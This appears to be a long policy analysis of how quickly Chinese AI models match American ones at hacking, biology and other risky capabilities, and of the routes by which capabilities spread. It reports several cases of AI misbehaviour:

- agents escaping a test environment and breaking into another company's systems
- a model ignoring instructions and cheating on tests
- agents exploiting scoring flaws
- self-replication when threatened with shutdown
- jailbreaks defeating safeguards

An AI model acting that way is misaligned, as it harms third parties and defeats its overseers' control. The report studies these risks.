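The table compares each Chinese model's lag in general ability with its lag in hacking. All the figures are backward-looking. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, both lags are measured to its October release rather than to when its weights were published in November.

| Chinese model | Measure of general ability | General lag in months | Hacking lag on single tasks | Hacking lag on networks |
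|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | 8 | 5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's nine benchmarks | 6 | 4 | Nearly 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 | – | 3.3 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 1.7 | – | 4.5 |

Hacking ability has lagged the frontier by roughly as long as general ability, with differences of up to about three months in either direction. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were closer to the frontier on single hacking tasks than they were overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro was further behind in hacking than overall, and Moonshot's removal of security material may be part of the reason. The choice of index may be another reason, because Kimi K3 also had a shorter lag on the Progress Index than on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

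The lag on networks was shorter for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro than for the models before them. Moonshot may have overcome some of the weakness in long operations, although AISI used different ranges for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI judged that the lag had broadly held since July.

### Whether a Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview

As of July 2026, Kimi K3 had not matched Mythos Preview on either The Last Ones or ExploitBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably matched it at attacking networks about six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or nearly seven months if the lag is measured to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights.

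That depends on Mythos 5 being at least as good at attacking networks as Mythos Preview. This is likely, because Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on hacking benchmarks. The small number of attempts is a bigger reason for doubt.

It is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can also write exploits as well as Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was about 25 points behind on ExploitBench, so its successor would have had to improve a lot in three months to catch up. Moonshot's internal scores did rise from 33 to 81 per cent, but on the easier test.

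The preview claim held for attacks on networks. If officials in April had expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview within four to seven months, they would have been right, though the match came near the end of that period. They would have had about two months longer than the 4.5-month lag behind Mythos 5 suggests. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and was only a little better, so counting from its release leaves out the first two months that Chinese developers needed to match the April jump.

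The Astra models allow another test. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra by 24 October, when Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with it. If followers again take no more than seven months to catch up, a Chinese model should be able to complete Zero Energy by late May 2027.

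## Biological misuse and loss of control as risks to the rival itself

A state can use a hacking model to attack a foreign target of its choice. It gains less from a model that helps with biological weapons, and nothing from one that acts against its developer's wishes, but either could do harm at home. These two risks are therefore the main test of the second reading of the preview claim, in which a rival's own models endanger the rival.

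A contagious pathogen can spread back to the country that released it. A state that wants biological weapons can also hire trained biologists, so a model that explains laboratory methods helps it less than it would help an amateur or a small terrorist group. The state still gains something, since some biological agents are not contagious and would not spread back to it. A model that nobody controls is useless as a weapon, and the first computers it can damage are usually its developer's.

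### When American developers became concerned about biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make and use biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Steven Adler (2025), who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, took the announcement as an early sign of what other models would be able to do. He expected other developers to reach the same level soon, as DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in four months. He conceded that Anthropic might have overestimated the danger, for instance if laboratory materials are harder to get than knowledge.

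Other American companies now take similar precautions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind puts Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for weapons of mass destruction but at the threshold for an alert.

Anthropic takes precautions against Claude Opus 4.8 helping people with basic technical training to make known biological weapons. It judges that the model cannot help experts to make new ones, a capability that would matter more to a state weapons programme. The biological danger that American models have previewed so far is therefore mainly terrorism and crime, which threaten China as much as the United States.

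It is unclear whether models have made such attacks more likely. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted virology-related laboratory work with or without help from mid-2025 models. The models produced no statistically significant improvement overall, although there were signs of improvement on some steps. Most participants in both groups failed to complete the whole procedure, so any difference was hard to detect. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* also describes uncertainty about how much AI raises the real-world risk.

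### What tests of Chinese models have found

The most detailed comparison comes from Reflection AI, an American company that tested its own open-weight model, Beam, against 12 others, eight of them Chinese. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on four sets of biology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation. Three of the sets required a model to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Each model took each set three times.

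| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best Chinese model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3, 59% | 49% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3, 48% | 38% |
| Practical virology | 107 | 21% | GLM-5.2, 56% | 52% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2, 61% | 61% |

The best Chinese models scored far above the experts on all four tests. The differences between models are less certain, because a test of 100 questions can have a margin of error of up to about ten points. Reflection AI also gave the models ten computer tasks in designing DNA fragments, and GLM-5.2 succeeded in every attempt. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, 46 per cent, on related tasks that involved getting around DNA suppliers' checks. Nobody made any DNA, so these results show skill at design but not whether the designs would work.

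Reflection AI then ran a small trial with people who had no scientific education. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used Beam, and each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. An expert gave the Kimi K3 group's plans an average of 6.6 points and the Beam group's 0.4. But 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total.

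The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but a trial of 20 people is too small to support that conclusion. One success in ten with Kimi K3 is compatible with a true success rate among such novices of anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The trial also had no group working without a model, so it could not measure how much either model helped.

Reflection AI tested no closed American models, so none of this gives a lag in months. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an estimate by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 came out 13 months after Claude Opus 4, so if SaferAI is right, a Chinese model probably reached the level that had worried Anthropic within about a year. That would fit the preview claim,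 but it is an inference from a single evaluation.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the company's model performed no better on chemistry and biology than Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and two American open-weight models, and concluded that publishing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Reflection AI justified releasing Beam in a similar way. By this reasoning, a capable Chinese open-weight model makes it easier for an American company to publish one too, so risk can also spread from followers to leaders. Both companies had an interest in finding that their models added little risk.

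CAISI instead tested whether models would answer sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show that they are useful. The test conditions also differed, because CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights but tested the American ones with all the filters that ordinary customers encounter.

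### Models that act against their developers' wishes

Loss of control depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Models from trailing developers may gain the ability to evade supervision after the usual lag, but whether they use it depends partly on how they were trained. An American model's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that an equally capable Chinese model will behave well, and vice versa.

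Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese institute, has studied models from both countries. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) selected 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, including GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max, and five were American, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The February version updated the experiments on hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It did not update the earlier experiments on biology and chemistry, which further limits the comparative evidence in those areas.

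Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was flawed. Agents that built up their own memories and tools as they worked reused unsafe tools and learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. Reminding them about safety gave only superficial protection. The researchers also tested whether models would copy themselves to other machines when repeatedly threatened with termination. More reassuringly, agents that took part in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe.

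The study compares models available at one time, so it can't show how long Chinese models take to develop a failure seen in American ones. But it gives reasons to expect the same failures in both countries. Any developer can let flawed examples into its training data, and companies in both countries are building agents that keep memories and use tools.

Real incidents provide little evidence about the order in which these dangers appear. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This danger was therefore seen first in American models, though an earlier incident inside a Chinese company might have gone unreported. In October 2026, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that Z.ai's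 GLM-5.3 had repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by Irregular, which Pogorelec (2026) also covers in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Ignoring instructions in a test is a much milder failure than breaking into another company.

How easily people can detect misbehaviour also varies between models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model of similar size, using another model as a monitor. In one test, researchers told the models that an authority endorsed an answer, and the monitor had to spot when a model deferred to it. Beam scored about 0.9 on a measure that rewards detection and penalises false alarms, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 0.5 to 0.6. But the two scored about the same when the monitor had to identify the steps a model had taken to solve a problem, and both did badly when it had to notice a model changing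 an ethical judgement to agree with the user. Chinese developers could not assume from Beam's results that their own models would be as easy to supervise.

### Whether safeguards travel with capability

Models can gain dangerous abilities along with useful ones, as Moonshot's did, but safeguards take separate work. A follower can therefore acquire the abilities without the safeguards, as happened with GLM-5.2. In SaferAI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

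CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks, which did not state a malicious purpose. An attacker could therefore get its help by leaving out the reason for the request. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. This loss of detail offers little protection once someone has downloaded the model and removed its refusals. The AI Security Institute reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its own tests of open-weight models.

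Some American models have weak safeguards too. Reflection AI also ran BioTIER, the benchmark by Marshall and colleagues, which contains 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused 61 per cent of the high-risk requests and Beam refused 65 per cent. The eight Chinese models and Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia, each refused at most 36 per cent. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in two closed American models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can at least block such prompts once it learns of them.

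Chinese developers have begun to make their own commitments. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. But in August 2026 it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work.

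*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with those of CAISI and SaferAI on the previous model, and others can repeat the tests on the published weights.

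Regulation may explain part of the difference. The Next Web cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that Chinese rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, so a Chinese company has a stronger legal reason to filter political criticism than virology. If that continues, an American model with its safeguards on will be a poor preview of the danger Chinese models pose inside China.

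### Shared dangers and distrusted warnings

If both countries face these dangers, each has a reason to help the other avoid them. Adler argues that cooperation would help the United States and China keep biological weapons out of terrorists' hands, and points out that governments have negotiated bans on chemical weapons before. Preventing misuse of American models would not be enough if a terrorist could download an equally capable Chinese one. Liu and colleagues call AI safety a global public good and urge developers to manage risks openly and together. The wider safety group that Zelikow and colleagues proposed, which China could join, is based on the same shared interest.

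A warning from a competitor may be self-serving. After testing DeepSeek's reasoning model in early 2025, Anthropic's leaders said it was the most worrying model they had tested because it had few if any safeguards on biological weapons, although it was not yet very capable. Adler acknowledged that Anthropic had an incentive to say so. In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would make the threat much worse. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect both companies of trying to discredit cheaper rivals.

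Bayes' rule shows how much such suspicion should matter:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a Chinese official thinks a danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real. If a competitor would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 60 per cent of the time when it is not, hearing the warning raises the official's estimate only to 27 per cent. If the competitor would issue a false warning only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate would rise to 69 per cent. The percentages are invented, but they show why a company's admission of a damaging failure in its own model should persuade more than its criticism of a rival's. Even admissions deserve some caution, since a company may exaggerate a danger to advertise how powerful its model is.

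Independent checking is a better answer to distrust. Z.ai can repeat Anthropic's tests on GLM-5.3, but it cannot examine an unreleased Claude model, so the earliest warnings, which would help a follower most, are the hardest for it to verify. Developers could partly solve this by sharing their tests, so that Chinese researchers could run them on Chinese models and trust their own results. Liu and colleagues already test American and Chinese models side by side, and SecureBio plans to offer BioTIER to developers for pre-release testing.

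Sharing tests works better for loss of control than for biology. A test of whether an agent obeys a shutdown command gives an attacker little help. A detailed test of weapons knowledge might be dangerous, and the experts who designed the marking scheme for Reflection AI's influenza trial left out several key steps for that reason. American and Chinese developers could begin by exchanging tests for disobedience in agents, because sharing them carries the least risk and a state has no military reason to want the disobedience to continue.

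## How a capability reaches a following developer

Since early 2025, Chinese developers have usually matched American models within two to nine months. Whether that continues depends on how they acquire new capabilities. A company that has to rediscover a method and train its own model needs months, while one that obtains a copy of the finished model can use it as soon as it has the hardware. Developers can combine several routes, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributed to a model.

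### Independent reproduction

A follower can repeat the leader's research, though this was much easier when leaders published more of their methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The paper concludes that leaders' new methods now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies.

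When a leading developer releases a model with a new ability, it also helps followers by showing them that the ability is possible, and the model's behaviour may give them clues about the method. The leader may have had to try many ideas without knowing whether any would work. DeepSeek took 130 days to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, although it may also have used OpenAI's outputs.

Reproducing a capability takes researchers' time and a lot of computing, because testing an idea means training models with it. Secrecy and a shortage of chips slow this work.

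### Falling training costs

A follower with less money can also wait for training to become cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe a model's performance p as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the developer's investment in computing, f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). It also lets developers train a better model on the same budget, so those with the most money can build more capable models too (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the best-funded companies and then to spread.

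The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training a model to classify 93 per cent of a standard set of images correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Both examples imply that the cost halved every six to seven months.

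Suppose that training a model with a dangerous skill costs $800 million at first, and that this cost halves every six months. The leader spends $800 million on each model, a follower spends $100 million, and a small company spends $12.5 million.

| Month | Cost of the skill | Who can afford it | What the leader's $800 million would have cost in month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 million | Leader | $800 million |
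| 18 | $100 million | Leader and follower | $6.4 billion |
| 36 | $12.5 million | All three | $51.2 billion |

The follower gets the skill after 18 months, but by then the leader's budget buys a model that would have cost eight times as much at the start. If H is the time in which costs halve, then

lag = H × log₂(leader's budget / follower's budget)

The follower's lag stays at 18 months as long as the budgets and H don't change. If the leader quadruples its spending and the follower doesn't, the lag for new capabilities rises to 30 months. This is a realistic concern, since the cost of OpenAI's largest models rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4.

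The lag shortens when training costs fall faster, which can leave defenders with less time. If costs halved every four months, the follower would be 12 months behind instead of 18, even though the leader still had eight times its budget.

The formula assumes that everyone learns of new methods at the same time. The lag is longer if only the leader knows a method, and shorter if only the follower does. Followers can also catch up if the leader reaches the point where a better model is no more useful for the task.

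Some dangerous tools may be cheap to develop from the start. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-3. They warn that similar tools could help with biological weapons. A government could afford to train such a specialised model without waiting for costs to fall, and tests of large American chatbots might give no warning of it.

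### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object to Chinese companies doing the same with American models without permission.

The distiller collects the stronger American model's answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them. It has to pay for access and for the computing to train on what it collects. It can start as soon as it can use the American model, but not before. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

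In that February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives higher figures and names more companies.

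| Developer | Exchanges in the February post | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
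| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September figures cover periods of different lengths. They average about 1.6 million exchanges a day for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek and 250,000 for Moonshot. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a Chinese model improved. Anthropic says that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, and that Alibaba used the material to train three generations of its Qwen models. Alibaba also used Claude in its research, for example to help build its training systems. Access to an American model can therefore speed up a follower's research as well as supply training data.

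OpenAI has made similar accusations. It warned American lawmakers of DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American companies, Computer Weekly reports. On 30 September 2026 it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI attributed parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

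The US government supports the companies' account. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint warning about DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

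The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusation when TechInformed reported it. Alibaba had not replied to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". In its September report, Anthropic accused SenseTime of distilling Claude too.

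Chinese officials have been more direct. The embassy in Washington denied the accusations and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reports. China's commerce ministry said the American government's claims had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) ("Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its models for 'distillation' training").

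Anthropic can see its own traffic, so it may well have good evidence that Chinese companies used Claude on a large scale. But outsiders can't check that evidence, and Anthropic competes with these companies. Showing how much Claude's outputs improved their models is even harder, because it would require a comparison with the same models trained without those outputs.

Anthropic responds to distillation by banning accounts, detecting suspicious patterns of requests, verifying identities and giving users only summaries of Claude's reasoning. These measures make distillation harder, but distillers have adapted to them. Restricting access to a model prevents distillation more reliably, and Anthropic has not seen any attempts against its restricted Mythos models. Even so, within five months Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. Moonshot evidently didn't need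 Mythos 5's outputs to reach that level, although outputs from other American models may have helped.

### Whether distillation explains Kimi K3

Some observers think distillation explains why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at writing exploits. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

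Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic; Kimi employee hits back") reports a sarcastic reply from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee. Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so the company must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days. The interval was 37 days by the release dates that scaling01 used. Either interval seems too short to train a whole frontier model, but Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs near the end of the process.

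Other evidence on the accusation is mixed. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and that some highlighted Kimi K3's own technical innovations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would not confirm the distillation. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved some of the answers for training. Most went to Opus models, so this supports the charge of distilling Claude more than the charge about Fable.

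The Decoder suggested that distillation could have produced Kimi K3's uneven scores. Moonshot may have trained the model mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks. It would have collected few answers to advanced hacking requests, because Anthropic's filters block them. Kimi K3 would then have picked up Claude's general abilities but not its skill at writing exploits.

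Z.ai's development of GLM-5.3 partly supports this idea. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards interfered. It switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. If distillation contributed to that result, strong safeguards at one American company do little good when a competitor's are weaker.

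But Anthropic's own research casts doubt on the explanation for Kimi K3. The company found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous hacking or biology skills even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because improvements in general reasoning carry over. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was far better than Kimi K3 at Anthropic's exploit tasks, even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. A lack of hacking examples therefore doesn't necessarily make a model bad at hacking.

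Researchers could test The Decoder's suggestion by training three copies of the same base model:

- Copy A learns from Claude's answers to general and programming questions.
- Copy B learns from the same number of Claude's answers, including answers to hacking tasks.
- Copy C learns from general and programming material that no American model produced.

If the suggestion is right, A should match B on general tests but do much worse at exploits. If C has the same uneven scores as A, the cause is the choice of subjects rather than distillation. The experiment would show only that distillation can produce such scores. Investigators would need Moonshot's training records to find out whether it did so for Kimi K3.

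Comparing companies would be easier but less conclusive. By Anthropic's count, Alibaba collected far more exchanges than Moonshot. If few of Alibaba's exchanges concerned hacking, its models should also be much weaker at exploits than at general work.

### Chips and export controls

A developer with the right methods and data still needs chips to train a model. US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China. Chinese companies can use less advanced chips, smuggle restricted ones or rent computing in other countries. Renting gets around the controls because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote access too, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-May.

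Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives examples of these workarounds. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Kratsios has also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover.

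Anthropic argues that the controls hold back Chinese developers and would hold them back much more if the government closed these loopholes. It describes two possible outcomes in 2028. If the United States tightens the controls and disrupts distillation, American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead, so a major advance in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030. If the United States does neither, or loosens the controls, Chinese models would be only a few months behind.

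The case for the long lead rests on how much computing power each side would have. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured in processing power, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Another study estimates that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If training costs halve every six months and the budgets of the two countries' best developers differ by the same ratio, the formula above gives a lag of about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range.

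The lag in 2026 was much shorter. A lag of six months would imply that the leader had only twice the follower's effective budget. The lag may be shorter partly because American companies use much of their computing to serve customers, so their advantage in training a single model is smaller than their advantage in total computing. Anthropic attributes the short lag to Chinese companies evading the controls and distilling American models.

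Critics of the controls argue instead that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to use computing more efficiently. Some evidence up to November 2026 supports them. The measured lag probably narrowed slightly while the controls were in force, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was far cheaper to run than GPT-5.5. Anthropic replies that developers need computing to discover efficient methods, so the side with more chips will also discover more of these methods. It also argues that Chinese innovations have not made up for the shortage.

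Chinese chips are a weaker argument against the export controls for now. Software problems put developers off them, and Chinese manufacturers lack the most advanced chipmaking equipment and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. New factories would take years to shorten the lag, whereas renting foreign computing can help with a developer's next model.

Z.ai's delayed flagship and Moonshot's expectation of longer gaps between models give Anthropic's view some support. A longer lag in 2027 would strengthen the case for restrictions, but it would not show whether the chip controls or the measures against distillation were responsible. If Chinese developers lost most of their access to American chips and models and still stayed within nine months of the US frontier, efficiency would be the better explanation.

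Anthropic's 12-to-24-month lead is a scenario that depends on its recommended policies working, not a forecast of what will happen without them.

### Theft of model weights

A rival that steals a model's weights needs hardware to run the model, but it doesn't need to know the training method, collect the data or pay for the training run. The lag for that model shrinks to roughly the time needed to copy it. Copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights at 100 megabits a second, for example, would take 31 hours. If the company limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, the same copy would take about 130 days, giving the company much longer to notice the theft.

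In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney argue that unreleased models are the greatest concern. Benchmarks of released models would not reveal that a rival had stolen an unreleased one. Covino and Delaney doubt that companies can protect these models on their own and want the government to help.

In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Trade secrets can help a follower reproduce a model, but they are not a working copy of it. Public cases are also a poor guide to how often anyone steals model weights, since a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may not know.

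The effect of one theft would fade as the leader released better models, unless the thief broke in again or learned enough to improve the stolen model. The thief could also distil the stolen copy without being blocked by filters or account bans.

### Open weights from American developers

When an American company publishes a model's weights, every follower can legally download the same weights it could have gained by theft. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Meta, which published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023. A follower's main cost is then the hardware to run the model.

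As of December 2026, American open-weight models give Chinese developers little they don't already have. The best of these models, Amazon's Ergo, is well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Chinese developers might still learn from Ergo's design or from a particular skill in which it is stronger. But if an American company published the weights of a frontier model, any government able to run it, including Russia's and North Korea's, would have that model's capabilities with no lag.

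### Consequences for the preview claim

Independent reproduction, falling costs and distillation best fit the preview claim, because they let followers advance as the leaders do and so tend to keep the lag fairly steady. Distillation fits especially well, since it copies the leader's abilities directly and cannot start until the distiller has access to the leader's model. If The Decoder's suggestion is right, the exception would be skills that safeguards prevent the distiller from copying.

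Theft or release of frontier weights could end the lag suddenly. Past lags can't predict when that might happen, so defenders have to allow for it separately. For example, if repairs take six months and a rival has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the model in that time, defenders have at least a 5 per cent chance of being too late, even if the usual lag is a year.

Chip controls, secrecy about methods, better protection against distillation and faster growth in American spending could all lengthen the lag. Companies could also lengthen it by keeping their best models internal, since rivals cannot distil a model they cannot access. But a model that rivals need two years to reproduce is more worth stealing than one they can match in six months, so defenders can rely on the longer lag only if companies also keep their weights secure.

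## From a capable model to a threat a state can carry out

When a Chinese company builds a model that matches an American one at hacking, the Chinese state still needs access to the model, computing power to run it, people who can plan an operation around it, and targets. Its leaders also have to decide that an attack is worth the consequences. How long this takes depends on the operation. An intelligence service that already breaks into foreign networks could try out a new model within days, but an army that wants to build the same model into its air defences may need years.

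### Access, computing and people

Any government can download open weights, but for a closed or unreleased model it needs the developer's help. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that Beijing can count on that help because the Communist Party leaves no firm boundary between the state, the armed forces and private companies. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that Alibaba and Tencent work under significant government oversight. However, a government that can demand a model may still make modest use of it. For example, The Cipher Brief cites the Chinese military's use of DeepSeek to modernise its healthcare system.

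Running a model takes far less computing than training one, and a team attacking a few dozen networks needs only a small fraction of the computing that a commercial service does. Chips become a constraint if the state wants to attack thousands of targets at once or use models throughout its armed forces. China would reach that limit sooner than the United States, since practitioners in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* say Huawei's AI chips are about two generations behind the leading international ones.

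The operators have to choose targets, check whether the model's reports are true, keep the intrusion hidden and make sense of what they steal. Large intelligence services already employ people who can do this. A state with a model and a trained team may still hold back, for reasons that tests of the model don't measure. The victim might retaliate, and an attack can expose a software flaw that the state wanted to save for a war.

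### What an attack costs

AISI calculated the cost of one attempt to attack one of its simulated networks, using the full 100 million tokens at the developers' advertised prices. It was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A human expert who needed 20 hours for the same attack would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. The figures for the Chinese models are approximate, because AISI ran them through other providers. A state that used its own machines would pay for chips and electricity instead.

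The cost of an attempt is lower than the cost of a success:

average cost per successful attack = cost per attempt / chance of success

If a model costs $46 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, each success costs $460 on average. A government could make 10,000 attempts for $460,000, which is a small sum for an intelligence service.

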